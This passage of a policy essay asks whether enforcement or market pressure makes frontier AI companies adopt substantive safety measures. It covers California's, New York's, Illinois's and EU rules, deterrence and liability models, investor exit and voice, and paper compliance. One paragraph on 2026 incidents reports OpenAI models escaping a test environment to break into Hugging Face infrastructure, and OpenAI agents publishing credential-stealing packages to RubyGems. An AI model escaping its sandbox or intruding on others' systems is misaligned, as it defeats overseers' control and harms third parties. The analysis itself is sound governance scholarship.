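# Regulatory Enforcement or Market Incentives: Which Makes AI Companies Adopt Real Safety Measures?

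## What separates real safety work from paperwork, and the two pressures on companies

AI safety measures are the steps a company takes to keep its AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or unintended behavior. Some companies take these steps voluntarily, while others act under outside pressure, which mainly comes from legal enforcement and market incentives. Legal enforcement means detecting breaches of law and punishing or correcting them through inspections, orders, fines and lawsuits. Market incentives are the gains and losses that come from a company's investors, lenders, insurers and customers.

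Americans are still debating whether governments should rely on regulation or market incentives to make AI companies safer. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that top AI executives met President Trump at the end of September 2026 to endorse industry self-regulation over government oversight, while Governor Gavin Newsom of California was still weighing a new batch of AI bills. Counting the safety policies that each approach produces will not settle the dispute, because a company can respond to either pressure by changing what it builds and releases, or by producing documents and carrying on as before.

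### What the measures are

The companies that matter most here are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Before a release, they run capability tests, in which staff or outside experts check whether a new model could, for example, guide a novice through making a pathogen. They secure the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its outputs, because a thief who copies them can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. They limit deployment, for instance by offering a model to vetted customers first. Once a model is in use, they monitor it for misuse and for signs that it is evading its controls. For the tests to affect what gets released, someone also needs the authority to stop a release when the results are bad.

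Developers usually set these steps out in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on how they will test for dangerous capabilities and what they will do when they find them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes for frontier AI and finds four elements in every one: a written framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Only the last two require a developer to work on a model, not just write and publish a document.

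### One duty, met in two ways

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) shows how much room this leaves. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. Among other things, the framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model.

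Two hypothetical developers have the same sentence in their frameworks: "We test every model for help with biological weapons and review the results before release." At the first company, testers get the model two months before launch, with its trained refusals switched off so they can see what it can do. One result crosses the company's danger threshold, so the head of safety delays the launch for five weeks while engineers build a filter and retest. At the second company, testers get the model four days before the announced launch date. They ask it a few dozen questions, it refuses most of them, and a manager who can't change the date signs off on the results.

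Both companies then publish the report that SB 53 requires at launch, which summarizes the assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Both summaries may be accurate, and a reader could struggle to tell them apart.

The first company took a substantive measure, meaning a step that changes a system, a release decision or a working practice, and that people would miss if the company removed it. The second practised paper compliance, which satisfies a demand in form without changing conduct. Scholars of organisations call the gap between stated policy and daily practice decoupling, and they attribute it partly to policies being easier to adopt than to follow. The second company may not have broken the law. SB 53 penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework, but a vague framework is harder to violate. This one promised only a test and a review, and the company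 did both.

### Three tests for telling them apart

One sign of real safety work is that a company sacrifices part of its product or schedule for it. The company might divert computing power to testing, withdraw a feature, or delay a launch. The developer that waited five weeks, for example, gave up five weeks of sales. Spending alone proves little, because paper compliance can also be expensive when it involves consultants and extensive documentation.

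Real safety work can also change a company's decisions. A delayed release or a narrower group of users is good evidence that someone acted on a test. A lack of changes is harder to interpret, because a developer whose models are harmless could run excellent tests for years and never postpone a release. In that case, it helps to ask whether the company said in advance which result would stop a launch and who would stop it.

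Real safety work is also easier to tell from paperwork when an outsider can check it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the most detailed American rules for such checks. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and give the auditor unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Illinois is the first state to require such audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

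Even this audit is limited, because the auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the statute, and much of the statute requires the developer to follow a framework it wrote itself. A company with a lax framework could therefore earn a clean report.

Elsewhere, outsiders have less information to judge by. CSIS reports that legislators in California and New York wrote mandatory outside checks into their bills and later removed them, in New York after fierce opposition. The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with its AI law, calls for outside evaluation, but a company may skip it if the new model resembles one already considered safe enough, or if the company cannot find suitable experts. California has since partly reversed course, and WilmerHale counts it as the third state, after Connecticut and Virginia, to set up a framework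 for independent verification of AI systems.

### How enforcement reaches conduct

Enforcement has four steps: a rule, the detection of a breach, a sanction, and a change in conduct, whether by the sanctioned company or by others that saw the sanction. Each step depends on the ones before it, so a heavy fine does little about breaches that nobody finds.

Each frontier AI company writes much of the rule it must follow, which is a weak point. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting developers to design their own risk management while empowering government to verify what they claim. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey reasonably defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. But a developer may rewrite a commitment it finds inconvenient, and SB 53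 requires only that it publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days.

Detection is probably weaker still, since most of what regulators know comes from the companies. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes this problem in detail. SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident", but three of them apply only after physical harm has occurred. If a foreign state stole a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would often not have to report it.

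Two incidents in 2026 raised doubts about what the European version of this duty covers. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the public and the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for such models, though it is unclear whether it had to. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by outcomes such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they are not binding on companies or courts. Two months earlier, OpenAI agents had flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report that incident to the AI Office, and the Institute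 for Law & AI suspects that legal uncertainty was at least part of the reason.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. As the institute points out, these summaries cover only the assessments a developer chooses to carry out, so a company that examines its models less closely has less to disclose.

Employees could fill some of the gap, because they would know about the four-day test. SB 53 protects staff who work on safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation. But a California State Assembly analysis shows that legislators removed contractors from that protection before the bill passed. New York's legislators dropped whistleblower protections from their law altogether.

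Even when a breach is known, someone has to act on it. Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and that office has many other responsibilities. The EU's AI Office starts by requesting documents, which Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes as the first of three escalating powers, with fines for providers that fail to respond or that mislead.

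The last link can also fail. A company may pay the penalty and carry on, which is easier when the maximum for one violation is at most 0.2 percent of its annual revenue. Or it may fix only the violations that are easiest for a prosecutor to prove. A missing document is easy to prove, but showing that a published framework had no influence on a launch would take internal emails and witnesses.

### How market pressure reaches conduct

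Market pressure starts with information about a company's safety. Investors, insurers or customers react to it in ways that hurt the company, so managers change what they do. Investors can sell or refuse to buy shares (exit), or they can vote, file proposals and negotiate with managers (voice). Insurers can charge more, attach conditions or refuse cover. Customers can leave, or write safety terms into their contracts.

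A model's safety is also hard to observe from outside, and the published reports come from the company, which may redact trade secrets and security details. Worse, a developer that tests thoroughly will find and publish more alarming results than one that barely looks, so a hasty investor may punish the more careful company.

Even people with good information may not act on it, because the harm would fall on somebody else, a problem economists call an externality. A bank that buys a coding assistant cares more about whether it leaks the bank's data than about whether the same model could help a stranger design a pathogen. An insurer can exclude a risk it doesn't want to price, which protects the insurer but leaves the product unchanged.

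If some buyers or investors leave, others may replace them at nearly the same price, in which case the company loses little. If the loss is significant, managers will look for the cheapest way to reassure whoever complained, which could be either better testing or a certificate.

Regulatory and market pressure overlap. Disclosure laws give investors information to act on, and SB 53's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk gives them some reason to believe it. Investors also learn from fines. When a share price falls after a regulator acts, both pressures are at work, and separating their effects takes some care.

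### The laws as they stand in December 2026

Four laws place safety duties on frontier developers, and only California's and the EU's are in force. The three American laws are closely similar. Their main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. All three define catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

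- SB 53 (California) took effect on 1 January 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.
- The RAISE Act (New York) takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets maximums of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.
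- The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Illinois) also takes effect on 1 January 2027, with the same maximums. The framework and audit duties wait until 1 January 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.
- The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The maximum is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

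Several of these figures have changed. California's legislators cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing it, according to the State Assembly's analysis. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act only on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU amended its AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, a regulation that applies from 27 July 2026 (Mayer Brown, 2026), and Wilson Sonsini's figures for fines date from after that change. More changes may follow in California, where an executive order directs state agencies to recommend a new definition of the incidents that developers must report.

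### Why a law is not yet enforcement, and a change is not yet an effect

The European dates show that a rule can take effect long before it can be enforced. The duties applied for a year before the Commission had the power to investigate, order corrections or fine companies, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. SB 53 has carried penalties since it took effect, but a company pays them only if the attorney general sues and wins.

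Companies may still act early because they expect enforcement later. A developer that improved its testing in the spring of 2026 might have been preparing for enforcement in August, reassuring a large customer, or following the wishes of its own researchers, and the improvement would look the same in each case.

Every major developer had a published safety framework in 2026, as California's SB 53 required, but that doesn't show that the law worked. The legislature wrote in the act's own findings that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks as best practice. To a fair extent, the law copied the industry. CSIS finds the same pattern across the states, where modest bills that mirrored company practice became law and more demanding ones failed.

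A single event can also set off several pressures at once. After a breach like the one at Hugging Face, regulators and customers ask questions and engineers start fixing things, all in the same week. Whatever the company does next comes after all of these pressures, so the order of events can't show which one mattered.

To isolate a cause, researchers must estimate what the company would have done otherwise, usually by comparing it with similar companies that did not face the pressure. Only a handful of firms train frontier models, far too few for a statistical comparison between developers just above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold and those just below it. Industries with thousands of inspected factories or listed companies allow much better comparisons.

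## What economic and organisational theory predicts

Economists and sociologists both study why companies break rules. Economists ask whether the pressure on a company is strong enough to make a safety measure worth its cost, while sociologists of organisations ask what the company does once the pressure is strong, since producing documents usually costs less than changing conduct.

### How large a penalty has to be

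Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968, assumes that a person commits an offence when it promises more than any other use of the same time and resources. Offenders need no special motives, only different costs and benefits. For a company that cares only about its expected profit, the idea reduces to one line:

*comply if p × f > b*

Here p is the probability of a sanction, f is the size of the sanction, and b is what the company saves by not complying.

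The table assumes a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue that would gain $500 million by skipping a five-week safety delay. The gain is only about half a week's revenue because the company would keep selling its older models during the delay. The table shows how likely a sanction would have to be before the delay became the cheaper choice.

| Sanction | Equivalent in revenue | Probability needed to outweigh $500 million |
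|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California's maximum per violation) | About 10 minutes | Out of reach, even with certain detection |
| $3 million (New York and Illinois, later violations) | About 32 minutes | Out of reach, even with certain detection |
| $1.5 billion (EU maximum, 3% of turnover) | 11 days | 33% |
| A two-week halt to all sales, about $1.9 billion | 14 days | 26% |

California would have to prove 500 separate violations to leave the company worse off for its choice. If the chance of a sanction is 10 percent, a $1 million fine deters a violation only when the violation saves the company less than $100,000. Such a fine might persuade a company to publish a missing report but not to postpone a launch.

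The maximum European fine could deter a company, but a one-in-three chance of being fined is hard to reach. It requires about a 70 percent chance each of detecting the breach, pursuing it and proving it. The Commission can also fine a company much less than the maximum. A $500 million fine would only cancel the gain, even if the company were certain to receive it. An order to stop selling could be a stronger deterrent, because its cost grows with every week that the model stays off the market.

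Becker's model implies that the state should let the chance of punishment fall towards zero and raise the fine to match. If a company cares only about the average penalty, a rare, heavy fine deters it as well as a frequent, light one, and costs less to enforce because the state needs fewer inspectors. With a 1 percent chance of a sanction, though, deterring this developer would take a fine of $50 billion, its entire annual revenue. Many companies could not pay such a fine, and Becker recognises that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is that severe.

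The formula also treats a company as a single decision-maker. Shareholders bear the fine, while the manager who insisted on the launch date may already have collected a bonus, which weakens the deterrent. The risk of losing researchers strengthens it, since a developer known for breaking safety law could lose people it can't easily replace. The numbers are therefore a rough guide to whether the financial incentive alone would be enough to make a company comply.

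### When a company cannot pay for the harm

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when the harm it might cause exceeds its assets. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that such a company treats any liability larger than its assets as if it were equal to them, because it can't lose more than it owns. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets decides to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and then spends too little on its safety.

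The same arithmetic applies to a rich AI company if the possible harm is large enough. Suppose a release carries a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, and the $500 million delay would cut that chance to 0.9 percent. The delay prevents $1 billion of expected harm, so it is worth its cost. But a developer with $100 billion in assets can pay for only a tenth of the damage. Under strict liability, where a company pays for any harm it causes, the delay saves the developer only $100 million in expected payments, so the developer releases the model without waiting.

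A negligence rule, under which a company pays only if it took too little care, does better here. A careless developer faces a 1 percent chance of losing $100 billion, and this expected loss of $1 billion is more than the delay costs. But if victims have only a 40 percent chance of suing successfully, the expected loss drops to $400 million and the developer skips the delay again.

Negligence also requires a court to decide how much care was enough, and low standards across an industry don't settle that question. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 American case in which a court held that operating a tugboat without a working radio receiver breached the duty of care, even though tugs commonly lacked one. They argue that voluntary AI standards could acquire legal force in the same way, because a court can use them as evidence of reasonable practice.

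A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy liability insurance. If the developer with $100 billion insured itself against the full $1 trillion, nine-tenths of the premium would cover losses it would never have to bear. Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) therefore considers making insurance, or a minimum level of assets, a condition of doing business. Either requirement may shut out smaller companies that ought to be operating.

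Compulsory insurance improves care only when the insurer can observe that care. In the nuclear example, an insurer can check that the utility has installed a safety device but may not be able to tell how well the utility trains its operators. An insurer of AI companies would probably have similar trouble. It could confirm that a filter against dangerous requests is running but would struggle to find out whether a bad test result would stop a launch.

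### Liability, regulation or both

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) argues that the choice between lawsuits after an accident and rules before it depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Frontier AI developers know far more about their models than any regulator does, which favors liability. But the worst harms exceed any company's assets, and victims of an engineered pathogen might never trace it to a conversation with a chatbot. Both of these problems favor regulation. Shavell (2012) points out that courts examine a company's care only after harm has occurred, whereas regulators also have to check companies that never hurt anyone. This makes negligence cheaper to enforce, but the saving is worth little if the first case follows a catastrophe.

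Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts the trade-off in mathematical form. Society wants each company to choose the level of care, x, that minimises

*x + r(x) × h*

where r(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care and h is the harm it would do. A company that fears only lawsuits minimises something smaller:

*x + r(x) × q × (h or y, whichever is less)*

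Here q is the chance that victims sue and y is the company's assets. If q is below 1, or y is below h, the company takes too little care.

A regulator can't observe each company's h, so it sets one standard suited to the average company. The standard is then too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Combining the standard with liability helps, because the regulator can relax the standard and the fear of lawsuits will push the more dangerous companies beyond it. But if lawsuits are unlikely enough, or companies' assets small enough, liability adds nothing because no company goes beyond the standard.

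This suggests that different AI harms call for different mixtures of lawsuits and regulation. Lawsuits could add a lot when a coding agent deletes a customer's files, since the victim knows whom to blame and the company can pay. For mass-casualty harms, prevention would have to depend mostly on the rule itself. Regulators may also know things about those harms that developers don't, such as classified intelligence on weapons programmes. In Shavell's extended model, which covers this case, a regulatory standard can correct companies that underestimate the danger.

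### What investors can do by selling and by voting

*The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, 2001) models how investors' exit might change a company's conduct. When some investors stay away, the others must hold more of the company. They bear more of its risk and demand a higher return, which raises the company's cost of capital. If the increase exceeds the cost of reform, the company reforms.

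Berk and van Binsbergen, in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021), asked how large the increase would be. Their answer depends on how much of the market's wealth the objectors hold, how much of the market the shunned companies make up, and how closely those companies' returns follow everyone else's. If all shares are equally volatile, the result is approximately:

*rise in cost of capital = m × w/(1 − w) × d × (1 − ρ²)*

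Here, m is the extra return investors expect from shares over safe assets, w is the objectors' share of wealth, d is the shunned companies' share of the market, and ρ is the correlation between the shunned companies' returns and those of other companies.

Suppose m is 6 percent, investors with a fifth of all wealth boycott companies worth 5 percent of the market, and ρ is 0.9. The boycotted companies' cost of capital then rises by about 0.014 percentage points. On $100 billion of capital, that is $14 million a year, which is trivial compared with a delay costing $500 million. The effect is small because diversified investors can easily swap one share for another, so a slight discount is enough to attract new buyers. Using figures for actual ethical investment, Berk and van Binsbergen found an increase of less than 0.01 percentage points.

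The model describes large public markets, but some frontier developers have raised their money privately from far fewer investors. If one large investor refused to fund such a company, the loss could hurt it more than the formula implies, at least until another investor stepped in.

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) argues that investors have more influence when they vote than when they sell their shares. The $500 million delay costs a shareholder who owns a millionth of the developer $500. It prevents $1 billion of expected harm to others, so the net social gain is $500 million. A shareholder who values a dollar of benefit to strangers at only a thousandth of a cent would value that gain at $5,000 and vote for the delay. If the shareholder sold in protest instead, somebody else would buy the shares and the launch would go ahead.

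Mild concern among a majority of shareholders is therefore enough for voice to succeed. If most shareholders are purely selfish, Broccardo and colleagues find that exit works better, though neither tool generally achieves the best outcome. The argument also depends on shareholders' votes binding the company and on shareholders knowing what they are voting on. A founder with a controlling block of votes can ignore everyone else, and a shareholder who sees only the company's own safety report may not know that a delay is needed.

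### Harm to strangers and the race to release

Investors can leave externalities out of their calculations entirely. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) values an AI investment as its expected return minus a deduction for uncertainty, which grows with the spread of possible returns and the investor's dislike of risk. The paper acknowledges that the expected return counts only the investor's own gains and losses, so harm to outsiders is included only if someone explicitly adds it.

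The law can make companies pay for some of the harm they cause to others. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, BP's market value fell by $105 billion, and the company eventually paid $65 billion for clean-up and legal settlements. Tomei and colleagues present BP's later changes as evidence of what investors can achieve. But much of the cost that alarmed those investors arose because the law made BP pay for damage to other people.

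Better information won't necessarily make investors more cautious. Tomei and colleagues model an investor's risk aversion as rising or falling exponentially with the amount of missing information. At the sensitivities they plot, one unit of missing information raises risk aversion by 65 percent if it makes the investor nervous, or lowers it by 39 percent if it makes the investor overconfident. Disclosure would therefore make overconfident investors more cautious, but it would reassure nervous ones and might bring more money into a risky company.

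Customers can be slow to reward safety even when it protects them. Arbel (2026) notes in *Catalytic Regulation* that Ford sold seat belts as a $9 extra in 1956 and gained no competitive edge from its safety campaign. Henry Ford II reportedly said that "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars." Volvo made the three-point belt standard in 1959 and eventually built a famous brand on safety, but a frontier developer deciding on next month's launch can't count on a reputation that may take years to attract customers. Customers also have less reason to pay for a safeguard against bioweapons than for a seat belt, because the safeguard mostly protects other people.

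Competition to release first further discourages caution. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), modelled teams that can develop AI faster by skimping on safety. In their model, the danger increased when there were more teams and when teams knew how far along they and their rivals were. Kierans and colleagues also warn that competition rewards AI companies for putting capabilities ahead of thorough safety work.

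In a simple case with two developers, each loses $100 million in postponed sales if both wait five weeks. If only one waits, it also loses $400 million in business to its rival. Each company is therefore $500 million better off skipping the delay, whatever the other does. Both skip it, even though they might have accepted a joint delay costing each of them $100 million.

A law that binds both companies could give them that cheaper outcome, which is one reason a developer might sincerely ask for regulation. However, a company would still gain $500 million by cheating, so the penalty has to exceed that amount. Investors who own shares in both developers also have a reason to favor a joint delay, since they gain nothing when one company takes business from the other. They would need votes in both companies to bring it about.

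### Why strong pressure can still produce paper

The arithmetic so far depends on regulators and investors being able to tell a safe company from one that merely looks safe, an assumption that sociologists drop. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt many departments and procedures because outsiders expect to see them. These structures bring legitimacy, which brings money and support, whether or not they help with the work. Where a procedure would get in the way, the organisation separates it from daily practice and avoids close inspection, while people inside and outside keep assuming that everyone is acting in good faith.

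Arbel recounts an AI example of this decoupling, in which OpenAI publicly promised its safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured but later left the team with only 1 or 2 percent. OpenAI got credit for the promise immediately, while outsiders had no routine way to check the allocation.

Vague laws make it easier for companies to show compliance without changing what they do. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law, which banned discrimination but did not specify what employers had to do to comply. Many created equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. These were visible signs of compliance but did not necessarily change whom employers hired or promoted. Edelman and colleagues later found that judges increasingly treated the mere presence of such structures as evidence of fair treatment,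 so employers had in effect helped set the standard by which they were judged.

Edelman thought these structures could have substance, because the people who staff a compliance office may take its purpose seriously and fight for it from inside. An AI company's safety team might do the same, so a department that began as a gesture could end up changing the company's releases.

Bromley and Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), distinguish two kinds of decoupling. Policy–practice decoupling is a gap between what a company promises and what it does. Means–ends decoupling occurs when a company follows its policy but the policy doesn't achieve its purpose. For example, a developer might give every model the same written biology exam and publish every score, even though the scores are weak evidence of whether the model could help someone in a laboratory. Bromley and Powell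 think that means–ends decoupling becomes more common as outsiders monitor organisations more closely. Inspectors can check that the exam took place much more easily than they can judge whether it was the right exam.

Legal rewards for compliance programmes can encourage companies to adopt hollow ones. Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), noted that American law often reduces a company's liability if it has an internal compliance programme, although there was little evidence that such programmes prevented misconduct. If courts can't tell a good programme from a hollow one, companies will buy the cheapest one that secures the reduction. The law then deters too little misconduct, and companies waste money on ineffective programmes.

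The deterrence formula can account for this if paperwork is added as a third option. Suppose the developer faces a 40 percent chance of the $1.5 billion fine if it skips the delay and does nothing else. Its expected fine is $600 million, while the delay would cost $500 million. An impressive set of documents costs $5 million and cuts the chance of a fine to 5 percent, for a total expected cost of $80 million. Doubling the fine raises that cost to only $155 million. At the original fine, the delay is cheaper only if a company with excellent documents and no delay still has about a one-in-three chance of being fined.

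The same goes for an investor or customer who accepts a certificate. The most important factor for both regulatory and market pressure is therefore how often someone detects that a company's documents don't reflect real safety measures.

This is a particular difficulty for frontier AI because its laws rely heavily on management-based regulation, which requires a company to analyse its own hazards and plan its own controls (Coglianese and Lazer, *Management-Based Regulation*, 2003). The main alternatives are to prescribe a specific safeguard, which works if companies are alike and the regulator knows what is effective, or to set a required result, which works if the regulator can measure results cheaply. Management-based rules suit industries where companies differ and results are hard to measure. Coglianese and Lazer give food safety as one example, and frontier AI also fits well.

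A regulator that can't measure results will also find it hard to judge whether a company's safety plan is any good. Coglianese and Lazer warn that companies may plan without acting when their private interests diverge from the public's, so the government has to enforce the plans as well as collect them. California's SB 53 largely follows this model of regulating through company plans. Its fines are so small that its requirement that companies have a safety framework is unlikely, on its own, to change costly decisions.

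### Proposals that combine law and markets

Several recent proposals use law to create or direct market pressure. The most ambitious is the regulatory market in Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2026). Governments would set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators, but could choose which. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, and the government would suspend or revoke the license of any that failed to deliver the outcomes. Hadfield and Clark hope this would draw investment and engineers into developing better oversight methods. Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies that would be regulated.

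The main danger is that private regulators would win clients by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark admit this and cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as a warning of what happens without government oversight. They also concede that two or three developers may be too few to sustain competing regulators, and frontier AI is close to that situation.

A government can identify a failing private regulator of self-driving cars by counting accidents, but it can't wait for bioweapon attacks to judge a company that tests AI models for that risk. Hadfield and Clark propose that an expert group instead judge whether the company's work justifies "high confidence" that a model is not vulnerable to misuse. The experts would mostly be assessing methods, so means–ends decoupling could recur in the oversight of testing companies, which might use approved methods that do little to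 prevent misuse.

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, suggests a simpler way to enlist customers. Developers would register their frontier models with the government, and commercial buyers would face penalties for using a model without checking its registration, much as employers must check that a new worker may legally work. Thousands of buyers would then be looking for violations, making detection more likely at little public expense. The government could also halt sales quickly by suspending a registration, a far heavier sanction than a small fine. The weakness is that registration requires disclosure but does not set a safety standard, so unless the government acts on what it learns, buyers would only be checking that a model is registered.

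Tomei and colleagues would rely more on private parties. They want standardised disclosures about AI systems so that insurers, auditors, large buyers and investors can price the risks. In one of their examples, rising premiums led owners of commercial property to install new roofs. That case meets Shavell's condition because an insurer can see a roof, but the damage at stake is to the policyholder's own building. The main objection is that a company has no such self-interest in preventing harm to strangers unless the law makes it liable. Tomei and colleagues accept that market forces alone can't protect society.

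Kierans and colleagues propose capping the liability of developers whose safety practices are certified. Their model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the American nuclear industry must pay after an accident. A cap could persuade developers to accept more scrutiny, but it would also make them judgment-proof by statute. If the developer in the earlier example could lose only $10 billion instead of $100 billion, its expected loss from negligence would fall from $1 billion to $100 million, which is less than the cost of the delay. Safety would then depend almost entirely on how good the certification was.

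Arbel prefers rewards to penalties, partly because new mandates face political hostility in the United States. The proposal includes tax credits for safety research, preference in government purchasing, and tax reductions for customers who use certified systems. A 10 percent credit on a tenth of the developer's $50 billion in sales would be worth $500 million a year to the company and its customers together, as much as the delay costs. But the government would have to distinguish safety research from ordinary product development, and scores on many safety benchmarks rise simply because models become more capable. Arbel proposes audits to deal with this problem and argues that companies would have little reason to cheat for modest subsidies, though that argument weakens as the rewards grow.

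### Predictions that evidence can test

Records from other industries, and from AI companies themselves, could contradict these theories in several ways.

- Inspectors who can see actual conduct should change it more than a higher maximum fine does, especially where the fine is small compared with the savings. If companies made expensive changes under tiny penalties and rare inspections, the deterrence formula would be missing something important, perhaps reputation or professional pride.
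- An auditor whose income depends on the company under audit should report fewer problems than an independent one, and companies should behave better when the auditor becomes independent.
- Selling shares should barely affect a large listed company. Votes and negotiations should achieve more, but mainly where shareholders are diversified and no founder controls the outcome.
- Share prices should fall further after harm to customers or investors than after equal harm to strangers, except where fines or lawsuits bring the strangers' losses back to the company.
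- Companies that could not pay for a disaster should take less care than richer companies doing the same work. Compulsory insurance should narrow the gap only where insurers can check precautions.
- Rules that ask for a plan should quickly produce plans. Conduct should follow where inspectors test the plan against practice, and lag where they only collect it.
- A developer should rarely accept a long, costly delay alone while its rivals are free to release. Repeated delays of that kind, without a legal threat or a demanding customer behind them, would be evidence that some companies act on safety for reasons of their own.

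## Experiments with inspections, auditors, publicity and investor requests

Researchers have tested several of these predictions on factories and listed companies. In the best tests, they randomly choose which companies get an inspection, a new auditor or a letter, so that the chosen companies are similar on average to the rest. If the two groups then behave differently by more than luck would explain, the pressure is very likely the cause.

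### Random safety inspections

The effects of ordinary safety inspections are hard to measure because inspectors often visit workplaces where something has just gone wrong. These workplaces already have more injuries than others, and injury rates usually drop after a sudden spike even without an inspection.

Between 1996 and 2006, Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection, which made a fair comparison possible. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) matched 409 of the inspected firms with 409 that were eligible but not chosen. They paired each inspected firm with the one closest in number of employees in the same industry and region.

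They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims because the logs that firms keep for the safety agency can mislead. Levine told a congressional subcommittee in June 2012 that inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, so recorded injuries can rise while real injuries fall. After federal regulators fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. AI incident reports could follow the same pattern, so a jump in reports after a crackdown might be a sign of better reporting.

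The inspected firms had 9.4 percent fewer injuries than the control firms (95 percent confidence interval, roughly 2 to 18 percent), and the cost of their injuries fell by 26 percent (interval, 8 to 51 percent). The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined. Better paperwork alone would be unlikely to produce this result.

The researchers also looked for damage to the businesses and found none. By 2006, 4.4 percent of the inspected firms had gone out of business, compared with 5.6 percent of the control firms, a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence against job losses is stronger than the evidence against lost sales. The confidence interval for employment runs from a 0.5 percent loss to a 5.8 percent gain, while the interval for sales runs from an 8.4 percent loss to an 8.8 percent gain. Inspections could therefore have reduced sales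 by several percent without the study detecting it.

A larger trial by the same three researchers found a smaller effect on injuries. It covered 13,251 American workplaces, most with two to four times the average injury rate, that were entered in lotteries for federal inspections between 2001 and 2010. According to Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy that funded the study, being selected for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3 percent over about four years. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Inspectors never reached about a fifth of the selected workplaces and visited about a quarter of the unselected ones within three years, so comparing the two groups understates the effect of an inspection. Among workplaces that inspectors did reach, inspections reduced serious injuries by an estimated 4 percent, or 0.8 per workplace. At about $3,400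 per inspection, the agency spent roughly $4,250 for each serious injury it prevented.

Inspections probably do make workplaces safer, but the effect may be smaller than 9 percent, and fear of punishment may not explain all of it. Levine estimates that each Californian inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years, so firms often benefited when an inspector pointed out a hazard. An AI developer would save much less by preventing harm to strangers, so it might need a stronger threat of punishment.

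### Who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit an environmental audit every year. An audit firm visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Normally, the factory chooses and pays the auditor.

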